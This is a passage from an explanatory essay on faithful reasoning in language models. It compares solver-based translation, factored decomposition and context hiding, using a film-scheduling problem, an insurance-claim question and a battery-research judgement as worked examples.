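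As He and Wang found, solvers help most on problems that are easy to state formally but need a lot of search, and least when the difficulty lies in knowledge or interpretation. But the amount of search at which solvers start to help keeps rising as models improve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer the newest models, so that threshold has probably risen further since these tests.

### Equal accuracy does not mean equal faithfulness

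All four models in Wang and colleagues' study scored 100% on PrOntoQA both with and without a solver, but only the solver version guaranteed that the answer depended on the written reasoning. Because accuracy was the same, someone who wants faithfulness can get it on these problems with almost no downside.

The tie also makes the guarantee less informative than it was with Codex, because a model that can solve a logic problem on its own can choose formulas that produce an answer it already has.

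Some tasks don't need a faithful chain. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validation program, which rejects invalid plans however the model arrived at them, so a user who only wants a valid plan can rely on that check. Faithfulness matters more when nobody can check the answer directly, as with many legal and scientific judgements. Those questions are also the hardest to translate for a solver.

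### Computing, time limits and readability

Methods that divide the reasoning need many more model calls. When Selection-Inference uses a search that keeps three traces and extends each in five ways, every step after the first takes about 60 calls, 15 each for selecting, inferring, checking whether to stop, and scoring. LINC translates each problem ten times. He and Wang allowed up to ten attempts to fix code that didn't run. These attempts raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 49% to 71% when it wrote Prolog without a worked example, but 80 of the 1,319 problems still had no working program.

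The solver itself can need very little computing power. Corrêa and colleagues' planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. But a solver can also run out of time or memory. The best planner left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved. On the largest logic-grid puzzles, Prolog ran out of memory and returned nothing, while Python's constraint library solved 12.5% of those with six houses and six features.

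Formal languages also limit what a question can be about. Xu and colleagues' four solvers don't cover probability or reasoning about time, and Wang and colleagues excluded both from their tests. Researchers He and Wang found that statements about what is possible or necessary need careful definitions that a model may get wrong.

Hiding context can remove information that helps the model. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in the planning tasks with random letters, GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 instead of 245. The change did not affect the planners. In Amonkar and colleagues' experiments, placeholders did not lower accuracy, probably because the models only had to describe the problem and a program solved it.

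Finally, many people can't read the chain because it contains code. In one of He and Wang's puzzles, the person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow. In Python, this clue becomes `lambda r, y: abs(r - y) == 1`, which means that their house numbers differ by one. He and Wang prompt the model to copy each clue into a comment above its line of code. This makes the two easier to compare, but a reader still has to understand the code to know whether they match.

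### A scheduling problem

A film studio has ten scenes and five crew stations. Each scene goes through the stations in a fixed order, and each station handles one scene at a time. The producer wants the shortest schedule and adds, "I expect the Franklin scene will finish first."

A solver suits this problem. If the model writes the rules as constraints and CP-SAT finishes its search, the result is the shortest schedule that satisfies every constraint in the program. If the time limit stops the search, the studio gets the best schedule found so far, without proof that it is the shortest. Whether there is such a proof also depends on the kind of program the model writes. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, reports that several newer models often write their own approximate search methods instead of calling a solver directly. The answer still comes from running the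 program, but there is no proof that it is the best one.

The producer's remark could lead the model to add a constraint that the Franklin scene finishes first. A program that checks the schedule against the original rules would still pass it, because the schedule would be valid, only longer than necessary. Someone would have to find the extra line in the code, which is easier in a narrower formal language. Sharma and Sharma designed one with seven kinds of statement, in which `before("a", "b")` means that task a must end before task b starts. With it, Qwen3.5-27B's share of feasible schedules rose from 21.7% to 55.3%, but the language can express only scheduling problems.

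The studio could also replace names and durations with placeholders, so that the model can't settle on a schedule before it writes the program. Other ways of restricting context fit less well. Selecting a fifth of the text as a rationale would drop durations that the schedule needs. Factored decomposition could hide the producer's remark from the copies of the model that extract each scene's details. But the hard part is working out how the scenes compete for stations, and the last step would have to do that with the remark in view. If the model had to answer from its chain alone, the schedule would depend on the written text but could still be invalid.

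### A question about a contract

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, asked seven models whether a simplified hospital insurance policy covered nine claims. In one claim, a police officer's son bit the officer's ankle while the officer was off duty. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, but this one didn't, so it was covered. Most of the models wrongly rejected the claim when they answered directly.

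Translating the policy into Prolog usually made the results worse. Five of the models fell from 78% of questions correct to between 41% and 73%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81% to 63%, partly because it sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or". The policy would then refuse a claim only if the claimant was, for example, both injured while firefighting and at least 80 years old. OpenAI's o1-preview did about equally well both ways, at 88% and 89%. Many programs were too ambiguous to run, so the researchers often worked out the results by hand. The experiment used only nine questions and older models.

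A solver could guarantee that a decision follows from the encoded policy and facts of the claim. It couldn't rule out an encoding error, such as "or" becoming "and", or settle whether an injury "arises from" police service when the case is less clear than a bite at home. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) points out that policies and legal texts state only fragments of their logic explicitly.

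An insurer could reduce the risk by having lawyers and programmers encode the policy once and check it carefully. The model would then translate only the facts of each claim, which a claims handler could review without reading the rest of the program. Kant and colleagues took a step toward this by giving the model a prepared framework for the encoding, and they describe the results as promising.

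Restricting context also helps here. A selector could pass only the relevant clauses to the model that decides, which would guarantee that no other clause affected the decision directly. But if it left out the clause requiring a sickness or an accidental injury, the decision might be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the quoted clauses alone that one was missing. With factored decomposition, a fresh copy of the model could answer "Did this injury arise from police service?" without knowing whether the claimant or the insurer was asking. That information would still have to be kept out of the final step, for example by combining the answers with a fixed rule.

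### An open-ended research judgement

A laboratory asks a model whether an early result on a new battery material justifies another year of work, and mentions in the prompt that its director has already told the board it does.

No program can settle this question, because people disagree about what would count as a correct answer. The model could write a formula that weights novelty at 40%, cost at 30% and the strength of the evidence at 30%, and Python would add up the scores correctly. But the model would have chosen the weights and scores after reading about the director's promise, so the calculation could make a biased judgement look precise. A solver is still useful for parts of the question, such as whether the measured improvement is larger than the measurement error.

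Factored decomposition offers more protection from the director's promise. Separate copies of the model could work out how many samples the researchers tested, whether another group has repeated the result and what the next experiment would cost. If these subquestions omit the promise, it can't directly affect the answers, but it can still affect which subquestions the model asks and how it weighs the answers. The laboratory could limit this by writing the subquestions itself and removing the promise from the prompt before any model reads it. System 2 Attention tries to automate this removal.

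Requiring the model to answer from its chain alone would add little. The recommendation would depend on the written assessment, but the model would write that assessment with the director's promise in its context and could decide on the recommendation first. Training methods such as CoT Gradient might make the chain more likely to mention the promise, but they guarantee nothing about a particular answer. The laboratory can test the promise's influence directly by comparing the model's recommendations on the same question with and without it.
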